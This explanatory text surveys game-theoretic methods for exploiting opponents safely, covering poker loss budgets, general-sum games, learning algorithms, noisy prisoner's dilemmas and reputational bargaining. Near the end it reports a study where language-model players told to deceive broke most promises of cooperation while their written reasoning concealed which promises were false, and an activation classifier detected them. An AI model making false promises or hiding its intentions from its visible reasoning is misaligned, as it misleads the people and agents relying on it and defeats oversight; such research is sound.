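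The last algorithm did best against all three opponents. It nearly doubled the agent's winnings against the random player. The opponent that started badly and then punished the agent couldn't win back its early gifts. Against the opponent close to equilibrium, the gifts were so small that none of the algorithms made much difference.

Starting from a worse strategy sometimes won more. Jeary and Turrini also worked out a strategy for three cards and stretched it over six. Without exploitation, it won only 0.036 per hand from the random opponent. But the last algorithm won 0.481 when it started from this strategy, compared with 0.270 when it started from the nearly exact equilibrium. The stretched strategy had a worst case of −0.098 instead of −0.061, which in effect gave the agent a loss budget of 0.037 per hand, so it could take risks from the first hand, before it had received any real gift.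 Against the opponent that started badly and then punished the agent, it did worse, averaging −0.047 instead of −0.035.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

An agent can also use statistics to judge when it has seen enough to act. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, the agent keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real one with high probability. Its expected payoff also stays above its safety value with high probability, but that guarantee does not hold if the real strategy lies outside the set.

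In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (July 2026), Li and Huang present a method whose safety doesn't depend on the model of the opponent. They tested it mainly on Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting.

The program first collects evidence on groups of similar decisions, such as all those in which the opponent holds a pair in the second round and faces a raise. In Leduc this gives 12 groups and 30 action frequencies to track. For each frequency, the program computes a confidence interval that stays valid no matter how often the program checks it. An ordinary 95 percent interval is meant to be checked once, and an agent that checked one after every hand would eventually find a "flaw" in a perfect opponent. Li and Huang use wider intervals, which keep the chance of any false alarm across all 30 frequencies and the whole match to at most about 5 percent against an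 opponent with a fixed strategy.

The program then builds a cautious model of the opponent. It adjusts the model for a frequency only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium value, and it assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. If the equilibrium frequency of raising is 10 percent and the interval runs from 25 to 45 percent, the program adds 15 percentage points to the modeled probability of raising throughout that group. Where it has not confirmed a deviation, it models the opponent as playing the equilibrium strategy.

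Next, the program computes a restricted response to this model, a strategy designed for an opponent that follows the model only part of the time. The model weight starts at 0. At six checkpoints during the match, the program tries higher weights, but it never raises the weight by more than two steps at once.

Before it plays a new strategy, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against exactly that strategy in the full game. If that amount exceeds the loss budget, the program discards the strategy and keeps to a lower weight. Otherwise, it plays the strategy unchanged until the next checkpoint. A bad model can therefore reduce the agent's gains, but it can't raise the expected loss in any hand above the budget. In Leduc, the check took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for computing the restricted response.

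### How the method performed

Li and Huang used 24 opponents. Twelve played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two glaring blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve deviated slightly from it at almost every decision. Each match lasted 800 hands with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each opponent. The gains below are averages over the last fifth of the match, in chips per hand above the equilibrium payoff.

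| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy it played |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | not checked |
| Random mix of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, weight fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule tries exploiting a suspected flaw in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response only after these trials have shown a profit. Against three opponents, it never gathered enough evidence to switch, kept losing money on trials, and finished with an overall loss. Using the same model, the random mix gained slightly more than Li and Huang's method but was almost 14 times as exploitable as the budget allowed.

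A fixed weight of 0.5 did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the benefit came from the restricted response and the cautious model. But without the check, a designer would have had to guess that 0.5 was safe. On a smaller set of six opponents, a weight of 0.7 had an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget.

The researchers also tried opponents designed to trick the program. One showed a clear weakness until the program began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. Another opponent played the best response to the program's current strategy in every hand. In the worst hand, the expected loss was 0.0633 chips, exactly as the check had predicted. Li and Huang found no violation of the limit in 36,000 such hands across three games. The limit follows from the mathematics,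 so this result is good evidence that the software works as intended.

The limit applies to each hand, so it is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee. An opponent that somehow kept the program at its full budget for 800 hands could take 120 chips. A designer who finds that unacceptable could set the budget from a running total of gifts and still check every strategy before using it.

### The cost of evidence

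Li and Huang's method made a significant profit from only 13 of the 24 opponents and collected less than a fifth of what a perfect best response would have earned, mostly because it had too little evidence. If an opponent raises 28 percent of the time in a situation where the equilibrium frequency is 10 percent, the program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference. A match of 800 hands supplied between 40 and 155 observations per group.

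A single ordinary 95 percent interval would separate 28 percent from 10 percent after about 25 observations. The program needs many more because it tracks 30 frequencies at once, checks them repeatedly, and ignores deviations below 10 percentage points. Since the final check limits the loss, a designer could use a less demanding test. The agent would then act sooner but would sometimes respond to a flaw that wasn't there, with any resulting loss still within the budget.

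Longer matches help the program find flaws. With settings better suited to them, it found something to exploit in 1 of the 12 slightly deviating opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc with five ranks of cards, the figures were 0, 1 and 4. Even a large flaw can go unnoticed if it rarely shows. Three opponents in the larger game made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response, but only in a situation that seldom arose, and the program won nothing from them in 800 hands.

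Li and Huang note that researchers have also recently used such tests to monitor groups of agents for strategic deviations, to decide when to punish a partner in a repeated game, and to check whether an agent follows a particular mixed strategy.

### Exploiters that learn from training

Li and Huang's program starts each match with no information about the mistakes opponents tend to make. A neural network can learn these mistakes in advance by playing many flawed opponents, and may then need fewer hands to recognize a familiar weakness.

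*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a network that takes as input a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. The network trained against past versions of itself and hand-made bad players, such as one that raises 95 percent of the time. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from those players and 1.16 from twelve others that weren't used in training. Its winnings fell by about half when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, so it was adapting to each opponent. It lost slightly against an equilibrium strategy.

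These winnings look far better than Li and Huang's, but the opponents were also much worse. None of the Leduc opponents changed its strategy during a match, so the tests don't show what would happen if one feigned a weakness. Nobody has calculated a limit on what the network could lose.

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) used subtler opponents, much like Li and Huang's slightly deviating ones. They made them by tilting an equilibrium strategy in one direction. Their network trained on 50 such opponents, then played 12 new ones over 3,000 hands. It earned 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy, a little under a quarter of what perfect best responses would have gained. Most of that gain came from one wildly aggressive player, against which the network earned 0.821 more per hand. It did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy against a player who called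 slightly too often, and 0.050 worse against the equilibrium strategy itself. Caen and colleagues suspect that the network bluffed too much against players who rarely fold. They leave formal limits on its losses to future work.

The loss to the frequent caller is worrying because that opponent wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Training had led the network to respond badly to an ordinary, steady habit. Li and Huang's check could catch such errors in a game as small as Leduc, since it works on any complete strategy for a hand, however it was produced. A designer could let a network propose each strategy and use the equilibrium strategy instead whenever the proposal was too exploitable.

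### Larger games

The check requires searching the whole game for the opponent's best response. This is easy in Leduc, which has only 288 distinct situations where a player must decide, but it isn't feasible in full-sized poker, where programs search only part of the game at a time.

Hidden information makes it dangerous for an agent to adjust its strategy partway through a game. In chess, a program can analyze the current position without using the earlier moves. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that in a game like poker, the best strategy for one part may depend on the strategy in parts the players never reached. For example, how often to call a late bet depends on which hands the opponent would have folded or played differently earlier. A program that ignores this can find a strategy that looks excellent for the rest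 of the hand but gives the opponent a reason to steer the game into that situation.

*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* adds exploitation to this kind of search. Its method can move gradually from safe play to a best response to the opponent model, with a proven upper limit on the agent's exploitability and a lower limit on its performance. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that strategies found this way may not always be safe or more profitable, and calls for methods that can withstand both deceptive opponents and inaccurate models. In these methods, safety depends on how the program constructs its strategy. Li and Huang instead measure the safety of the finished strategy, but they can do so exactly only in small games. They say the main problem to solve next is finding approximate checks that are still reliable at the scale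 of real poker.

Even in a small game, the guarantees cover only expected payoffs, so the agent can still lose more than its budget in a run of bad cards. They also assume that each game starts afresh. McCracken and Bowling warn that their proof fails when an action changes the situation the agent faces later. For example, a player who loses a hand may have fewer chips for the next one. Most importantly, the game must be zero-sum, because the agent measures gifts and losses from an equilibrium payoff that isn't generally guaranteed in other games.

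## How does the answer change when both sides can gain?

In poker, the strongest possible opponent is also the most spiteful one, but in trade or negotiation these are different opponents. A rational buyer wants a low price but also wants the deal, while a saboteur would be happy to see it collapse. An agent has to guard against each separately, and the loss budgets that worked well in poker guard only against the saboteur.

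### Where loss budgets go wrong

Suppose the other driver in Chicken could also ram the agent, giving the agent a payoff of −20 whether it swerved or went straight. Every strategy would then have a worst case of −20, so the safety value would also be −20. Even with a loss budget of zero, the agent could go straight every time and risk a crash with a payoff of −10.

Damer and Gini (2017) point out this problem in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* and don't use loss budgets in games where the counterpart has such a move. One example is a platform that can close an agent's account at will. Since nothing the agent does changes how much it loses from such a move, a designer could leave the move out of the calculation and set the budget from the counterpart's other actions.

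A budget can also be too strict. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose a stag is worth 5 to each hunter if both hunt it and nothing to one who hunts it alone, while a hare is worth 2 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting hare is the maximin strategy, and a budget of 0.1 lets an agent hunt stag at most one time in twenty. Two agents with that budget would get about 2 each, instead of the 5 each they would get by always hunting stag.

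An agent that only maximized its expected payoff would hunt stag whenever the other hunter was at least 40 percent likely to do the same. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) shows that an aversion to variable payoffs raises this threshold. For example, an agent that subtracts half a standard deviation from each action's expected payoff needs to be 64 percent sure that its partner will hunt stag. Hunting stag is the action with the variable payoff, so greater caution makes the agent less willing to cooperate.

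### Preparing for a counterpart that responds

Damer and Gini's own method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, prepares for three kinds of behavior at once. The agent has a prediction m of the counterpart's strategy. It assumes that the counterpart follows m with probability w, and otherwise sees the agent's mixed strategy x and plays its best response b(x). The agent also sets a floor under its expected payoff against every action a, in case the counterpart wants to harm it:

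$$\max_x\; w\,u(x,m)+(1-w)\,u(x,b(x)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u(x,a)\ge V-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } a.$$

Here V is the safety value and ε is the loss budget. The restricted Nash response used in poker also assumes the opponent follows a model part of the time, but it computes an equilibrium, and a general-sum game may have several. When it does, lowering the weight on the model can leave the agent worse off even against a best-responding counterpart. Damer and Gini prove that this can't happen with their method.

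The agent finds its strategy by solving one linear program for each action the counterpart could take. Each program finds the agent's best strategy among those that respect the floor and make that action the counterpart's best response. The agent then chooses the best of these strategies. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

Chicken needs two such calculations, one for each possible best response by the counterpart. Suppose the agent predicts that the other driver will toss a coin, and sets w at 0.5. Swerving is the counterpart's best response if the agent goes straight at least one time in ten. Within that range, the agent does best by going straight exactly one time in ten. Its expected payoff is −0.9 against the coin-tosser and +0.1 against the best-responder, an average of −0.4. If the agent goes straight less often than that, the counterpart's best response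 is to go straight, and the agent does best by always swerving, which averages −0.75. The first strategy has the higher average, but its worst case is −1.9, so it needs a budget of at least 0.9. With a smaller budget, the agent always swerves.

Damer and Gini demonstrate the method on Rock/Spock/Paper/Lizard/Scissors, in which each action beats two others and loses to two. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Both players also gain 0.5 if their actions are neighbors in the game's circle and lose 0.5 if they are not, so they share some interests.

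| Agent's strategy | Against Rock | Against a best-responder | Against a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five actions equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spock 60%, Scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With a budget of 1.5, the agent plays the middle strategy when w is below 0.6 and always plays Spock when w is above 0.6. Switching to Spock gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 if the counterpart best-responds, so the expected gain and loss are equal at w = 0.6. The middle strategy gets 0.7 against a best-responder only if the counterpart chooses Rock. Paper is an equally good reply for the counterpart, but would leave the agent with −0.1. Playing Spock slightly less than 60 percent of the time makes Rock strictly better for the counterpart.

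### How the method performed

Damer and Gini let the agent adjust the weight w and its budget over 100 rounds. The weight starts at 0.5. After each round, the agent compares how likely the counterpart's action was under the prediction and under a noisy best response, and shifts w accordingly. The comparison allows for noise because a counterpart could fool a stricter test by always choosing its second-best action. The budget follows McCracken and Bowling's rule, which raises it after good results and lowers it after bad ones. The agent predicts by counting past actions, a method Damer and Gini chose because it is often wrong.

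The agent took 10 to 20 rounds to recognize a counterpart that knew its probabilities and best-responded to them, and then did well. An agent with only a loss budget earned just the safety value, because it treated this self-interested counterpart as a saboteur. The restricted Nash response also did worse. Against a real saboteur, the floor mattered most, and agents with a floor soon fell back on the maximin strategy.

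The third counterpart watched for 50 rounds and then best-responded to what it had seen. The agent reacted slowly because by then it had built up a large budget and was confident that the counterpart would not best-respond. GIGA-WoLF, a learning rule that makes no predictions and keeps shifting toward actions that earn more, adapted sooner.

The gains were larger in the Traveller's Dilemma. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets a bonus of 1 and the other gets a penalty of 1. Any pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium, but both naming 1 is the only one where a player who switches alone always does worse. If the agent commits to 10, the counterpart does best by naming 9 or 10, which gives the agent 8 or 10. Methods that assumed the counterpart would respond to the agent's strategy did well,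 while the others ended up with both players naming 1 or close to it.

All this relies on the counterpart knowing the agent's strategy or having time to learn it, so it doesn't apply to a stranger met only once. Damer and Gini also note that a mildly hostile counterpart holds the agent to its safety value, when the agent might have won the counterpart's cooperation by offering it more. They give no guarantee of how well the agent learns w. In his thesis, *Cooperation in Games* (2019), Damer considers applying the floor to the weighted average of the predicted and actual payoffs instead, but rejects this because an agent that trusted its prediction would lose the worst-case guarantee.

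### Three demands on a learner

An agent that meets the same counterpart many times affects what the counterpart does next. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out what a learning agent should achieve in this situation:

- Against counterparts from a class chosen in advance, its average payoff should come close to that of the best response.
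- Against a copy of itself, it should average about as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- Against anyone at all, its average should never end up much below the safety value.

The agent must meet these demands with high probability and within a reasonable number of rounds. The first demand covers only a chosen class of counterparts because no agent can learn to predict a counterpart whose behavior depends arbitrarily on everything that has happened so far.

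Their first algorithm, MetaStrategy, meets the demands for counterparts that never change their mixed strategy. It starts with the strategy that would earn the most if the counterpart best-responded. If the counterpart's choices then look steady, it best-responds to their frequencies. If not, it keeps its opening strategy when that is working and otherwise responds to recent play. Whenever its average payoff falls below the safety value, it switches to the maximin strategy until the average recovers.

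Steady counterparts are a narrow class. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and the counterpart plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last action. A common kind of learner, called "no-regret", tries to do as well as the best single action would have done against the counterpart's actual choices. Because defecting gives a higher payoff in any given round, this learner ends up always defecting and gets 1 per round. It would get 3 if it always cooperated. Powers and Shoham explain in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* that the learner ignores that its own defections cause the counterpart's.

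Later algorithms therefore cover counterparts whose choices depend on a limited number of recent rounds, which includes tit-for-tat.

| Algorithm | Counterparts it can best-respond to | What copies of it achieve together |
|---|---|---|
| MetaStrategy | Never change their mixed strategy | At least an efficient Nash equilibrium |
| Manipulator | Remember a limited number of rounds | At least an efficient Nash equilibrium |
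| PCM(A) | Remember a limited number of rounds | An outcome that can't be improved for everyone |
| CMLeS | Remember a limited number of rounds | A Nash equilibrium of the single round |

All four also protect the safety value. Manipulator is Powers and Shoham's extension of their own MetaStrategy. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) introduced PCM(A), which works with any number of players. *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) introduced CMLeS, which explores less and doesn't need its copies to agree on a plan beforehand. The drawback is that two copies of CMLeS in the prisoner's dilemma settle on mutual defection, the only equilibrium of a single round.

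Exploring can ruin a relationship. Two counterparts may both start by cooperating, but one defects forever once the agent defects, and the other defects forever once the agent cooperates. No agent can do its best against both, because finding out which one it has met may trigger permanent defection. Powers and colleagues therefore require only that an agent achieve the best result still possible after an initial period of exploration. That period can be extremely long for counterparts with long memories.

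Their tests also show how much pure caution lowers payoffs. In two-player games with payoffs from −1 to 1, maximin players averaged 0.103 when paired with copies of themselves, while PCM(S), a simpler relative of PCM(A), averaged 0.496 when paired with copies of itself.

The third demand can backfire in Chicken, because a driver who knows that the agent will always protect its safety value can go straight every time and wait for the agent to give way. Powers and colleagues conclude that two algorithms with this guarantee can never be best responses to each other in repeated Chicken. An agent may need the guarantee but has good reason not to disclose it.

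*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) proves a related limit for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. No learning rule for such agents can both lead its users to the highest total payoff in every game of a broad class and ensure that nobody gains by switching to another rule. The algorithms in the table have more information, since they are given the payoffs and observe everyone's actions.

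### Recovering from one mistake

Tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's previous move, works well until someone makes a mistake. Suppose players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ann and Bob are both playing tit-for-tat and cooperating when Ann defects by accident. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while she copies his cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

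Another slip can end the feud or turn it into constant mutual defection. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional*, call the probability of such accidents the noise level. At any noise level above zero, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average only 2.25 points per round.

A generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. Let g be the probability that it does. A counterpart that defects once gains 2 immediately, since it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs a counterpart that has returned to cooperation 3. If the counterpart cares about future rounds as much as the present one, defecting doesn't pay as long as

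$$3(1-g)\ge 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g\le \tfrac13.$$

A counterpart that always defects averages 1 + 4g, which exceeds 3 only if g is above one half, so one third is the tighter limit.

A contrite version of tit-for-tat handles the agent's own errors. After defecting by accident, the agent accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating, so the feud ends. *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) proposed a third approach for noisy games, called Pavlov, which changes its action whenever its last payoff was low. After a slip, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. The table gives long-run average payoffs per round.

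| Strategy | With a copy, 1% errors | With a copy, 10% errors | Against a constant defector, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 |
| Contrite | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.5 |

A generous agent loses a third of a point per round against a constant defector, whose own average rises from 1 to 2.33. It gains more than that against ordinary tit-for-tat players with 1 percent errors, averaging 2.92 instead of 2.25. Generosity is therefore worth using unless more than about two thirds of counterparts always defect. But an agent that never stopped forgiving would stay below its safety value of 1 against a constant defector. It could avoid this by defecting whenever its running average fell below 1, as MetaStrategy would.

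Contrition looks better in the table because it gives a constant defector nothing. However, it can't end a feud the other player started by accident, unless that player is contrite too. It also fails if Bob misreads Ann's cooperation as defection, because she doesn't know she has anything to make up for. This fits the tournaments and simulations in Wu and Axelrod (1995), *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where generous tit-for-tat was highly effective among players who hadn't adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster among those who had.

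### Learning from an erratic partner

Partners that are still learning make "mistakes" on purpose, because they try out different actions. Ganguly and colleagues show that an agent learning in the Stag Hunt can mistake this for a real change of policy and give up on cooperation for good. Their remedy is to slow the agent's learning when its partner is unpredictable. If the agent estimates that its partner cooperates with probability p, it multiplies each update to its own strategy by

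$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,p(1-p)},$$

where β sets the degree of caution. The multiplier is smallest when p is one half. In simulations, agents with this rule kept cooperating almost all the time despite severe noise that made ordinary learners stop. They did fail when the partner's behavior changed too drastically, which is the natural weakness of an agent that reacts slowly.

Errors also hurt cooperation between strategies that language models write. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) borrowed the design of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) and had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above. A simulated population of 12 agents started with equal numbers of each attitude, and the higher-scoring agents multiplied until only one attitude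 remained. Flipping 10 percent of actions made aggressive agents take over more often for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the simplest prompt, the share of runs in which they took over rose from 2 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2 to 14 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, probably because errors destroy much of what cooperators gain from meeting one another.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of a small model, Gemma-3-12B, play the game directly for 30 rounds, again with 10 percent of actions flipped. In one game without messages, between two players told only to maximize their payoffs, one player defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated out of step, much like Ann and Bob, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperation. When such players could exchange messages, the probability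 of returning to cooperation after a mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. A player could say that it regretted the last round and would cooperate in the next, which works like contrition but also tells the other player what to expect.

Players whose prompts told them to deceive sent the same kind of message but broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1 percent for the neutral players. Their written reasoning didn't reveal which promises they meant to keep. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations could separate the sincere promises from the false ones, although it had only 25 sincere promises to learn from. A counterpart would rarely have access to those activations.

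With two players, lying earned the deceivers little, because their partners stopped cooperating. Lying earned much more in a four-player game where everyone benefited from a shared resource that some of them had to maintain. A single deceiver among three benevolent players averaged 3.76 per round when players couldn't exchange messages and 7.13 when they could, while the average for each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The others could not withhold the benefit from the deceiver without losing it themselves.

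## What should a negotiating agent do about a counterpart that may never give way?

A seller that refuses to lower its price may be following an instruction it can't change, or it may be pretending in order to get a better deal. The pretense works because some sellers really will never accept less. An agent that can't tell the difference, and has no reputation for stubbornness itself, usually does best to accept a tolerable offer quickly. It can do better if it has a good alternative, or if it can prove that it will sometimes walk away.

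### Why it pays to look irrational

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* how a small doubt about one player changes what rational players do. They took a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, where players who are certain of each other's rationality always defect, and assumed a small chance that one player, Row, can play only tit-for-tat.

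A rational Row then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If Row defects while Column is cooperating, Column learns that Row is an ordinary rational player, and both defect for the rest of the game. If Row keeps cooperating, Column still thinks Row may return its cooperation. Near the end, too few rounds remain to make the pretense worthwhile.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier tit-for-tat examples, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If there is a 10 percent chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, the proof shows that a rational Row certainly imitates one as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If the chance is 1 percent, the threshold is 602 rounds. These limits are loose, so imitation may last much longer, but they don't depend on the length of the game. In a game of 10,000 rounds, even a 1 percent chance sustains cooperation in most rounds.

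Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Row's act works even though Column knows that Row is rational. Row isn't sure that Column knows, so Row keeps up the act in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column plays along because both of them benefit.

In bargaining, a rational player has reason to imitate a stubborn irrational type, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the type worth imitating is cooperative. Imitating stubbornness can leave both sides worse off.

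### Waiting for the other side to give up

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes two parties that can share a deal worth 1. Party i demands a share d_i, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Party i is stubborn with probability s_i, and both parties know these probabilities. Until they agree, the deal loses value for party i at a continuous rate r_i.

A rational party that proposes a compromise reveals that it isn't stubborn. Its counterpart, which might still be stubborn, then has no reason to settle for less than its full demand. Building on an argument by Roger Myerson, Abreu and Gul prove that the party that reveals itself gives in almost immediately, provided both sides can make offers frequently. Each side can therefore effectively only hold out or accept the other's offer.

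Suppose party j is deciding whether to wait a little longer. Conceding now would give it 1 − d_i, so waiting costs it r_j(1 − d_i) per unit of time. If party i concedes first, j gains an extra d_i + d_j − 1. These balance when i concedes at the rate

$$c_i=\frac{r_j\,(1-d_i)}{d_i+d_j-1}.$$

If i conceded faster than this, j would always wait, and if i conceded more slowly, j would give up at once.

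Only a rational party ever concedes, so the longer i holds out, the more likely it is that i is stubborn. If i concedes at this rate from the start, doubt about it disappears by its exhaustion time,

$$T_i=\frac{-\ln s_i}{c_i}.$$

After that, only a stubborn i would still be holding out.

Both parties must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. If j became certain first, a rational j would concede immediately. But i would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant concession rate. To make the timing match, the party with the longer exhaustion time concedes at the start with some probability.

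### A worked case

Suppose an agent and its counterpart each demand 0.6, and the deal loses value at a rate of 10 percent a day for both. The counterpart thinks the agent has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, while the agent thinks the counterpart has a 10 percent chance.

| | Agent | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being stubborn | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Concession rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
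| Exhaustion time in days | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| Probability of conceding at once | 0.9 | 0 |
| Expected payoff if rational | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Over 11.5 days of steady concessions, the chance that a party still holding out is stubborn rises tenfold. For the counterpart, it rises from 10 percent to 100 percent, but for the agent it would rise only from 1 percent to 10 percent. The agent therefore concedes at once with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance that it is stubborn immediately rises to 10 percent, the same as the counterpart's.

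Greater patience can put the agent in the stronger position. If the deal lost only 2.5 percent of its value a day for the agent, the counterpart would have to concede at once with probability 0.68, and the agent's expected payoff would be 0.54. Exhaustion times depend on the logarithm of s, so the agent gains more from being four times as patient than it loses from being a tenth as likely to be stubborn.

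A large demand weakens the party making it, because the other side has little to lose by waiting. Suppose the counterpart demands 0.8 and the agent demands half. Each side is as likely to be stubborn as before, and both lose 10 percent a day. The counterpart is now the weaker side and concedes at once with probability 0.37. The agent expects 0.31, compared with 0.2 if it accepts immediately.

### What a reasonable agent should do

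If everyone knows that the agent is rational, it has no reputation to protect and concedes at once. According to Myerson's result, this happens however unlikely the counterpart is to be stubborn, as long as the time between offers is short. The agent gets 0.4 in the worked example, but it would get only 0.1 if the counterpart could plausibly be a stubborn type that demands 0.9.

A slight reputation for stubbornness doesn't necessarily help the agent. With a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, the agent still expects 0.4, while the counterpart's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.58. The agent benefits only when its exhaustion time is shorter than the counterpart's. Abreu and Gul find a better outcome when both sides are very unlikely to be stubborn, the two chances are of similar size, and stubborn types might make many different demands. Delay then almost disappears, and two equally patient parties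 each get about half.

If the counterpart is software that can't move from its price, holding out only loses value. An agent that accepts 0.4 on the first day gets 0.4, and one that gives up after 11.5 days gets the equivalent of 0.13. The agent should accept immediately if the offer beats its alternatives, though it may be worth checking first whether the price is really fixed. Abreu and Gul mention a type that demands a certain share but would accept anything above 80 percent of it, and their results may fail when such types exist. A program that opens high and has a lower hidden limit behaves like this, so a slightly lower counteroffer could succeed.

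When two rational parties both pretend to be stubborn, they waste part of the deal. In the worked case, if each party has a 10 percent chance of actually being stubborn, neither concedes at the start, and a rational party expects a payoff of 0.4. Two rational parties would take about two days on average to agree and lose about 17 percent of the deal's value.

### What an agent can guarantee without shared beliefs

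These calculations assume that each side knows how likely the other thinks it is to be stubborn. Two programs negotiating with each other for the first time are unlikely to know this. If each wrongly believes that it is the stronger side, both will wait for a concession that doesn't come.

Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, objects that analysts introduce stubborn types because nobody can be sure what motivates a bargainer, but then assume everybody knows exactly how common each type is. He asks what a bargainer can guarantee itself if it knows only that its counterpart is rational and assigns at least probability s to the bargainer sticking to whatever demands it announced at the start.

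The highest share that the bargainer can guarantee is

$$\frac{1}{1-\ln s}.$$

This is 30 percent of the deal when s is one in ten, 13 percent when s is one in a thousand, and still 7 percent when s is one in a million.

To get this much, the bargainer must announce that share as its opening demand, then raise the demand over time to make up for the delay. If s is 0.1 and the deal loses 10 percent of its value a day, the bargainer starts by demanding 0.30 of the deal and demands all of it after 12 days. Wolitzky points out that people already bargain like this. Most US states make defendants pay interest on damages for the time before judgment, and striking unions sometimes demand pay for the days they were out.

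The guarantee has to hold even against a counterpart that expects the bargainer to surrender the whole deal soon. Each day without a surrender makes this counterpart more certain that there won't be one. It gives up waiting sooner if the bargainer's demand is modest. A modest demand leaves the counterpart a generous offer, so it loses more by waiting and will wait only if it thinks surrender is very likely, a belief that a few days without a surrender are enough to change.

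A fixed demand is much less safe. In the worked case, the side with s = 0.1 expected 0.58 from demanding 0.6, but that demand guarantees it only about 0.02, because a hopeful counterpart could hold out for more than 34 days. Even the best fixed demand, about 0.25, guarantees only 0.12. The equilibrium payoff therefore depends almost entirely on both sides having correct beliefs about each other.

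If the counterpart may be stubborn too, the bargainer has to multiply its guarantee by the chance that the counterpart isn't, since a stubborn counterpart might demand everything. In the worked case, the agent has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn and could guarantee itself only 0.16 before it heard any offer, so it has little reason to turn down 0.4. Wolitzky proves that the guarantee stays the same even if each side knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

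### What people do in the laboratory

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Kreps and colleagues' theory on human subjects and found that it predicted their behavior well. Bargaining experiments give it more qualified support. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, added stubborn players to a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game. Some subjects imitated the stubborn players, as the theory predicts, and others made low opening demands that gave the stubborn players what they wanted. But subjects made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than they should have. Lecture notes from 2024 on MIT OpenCourseWare similarly report that, in older experiments, uncertainty about the other side changes how people bargain, but there isn't strong evidence that they play the predicted equilibrium.

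If both parties have good enough alternatives outside the negotiation, a rational counterpart should gain nothing by pretending that it will never give way. Suppose both parties in the worked case could get 0.45 elsewhere. A counterpart that insisted on 0.6 would be offering the agent only 0.4, so the agent would leave. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel developed this argument in 2002.
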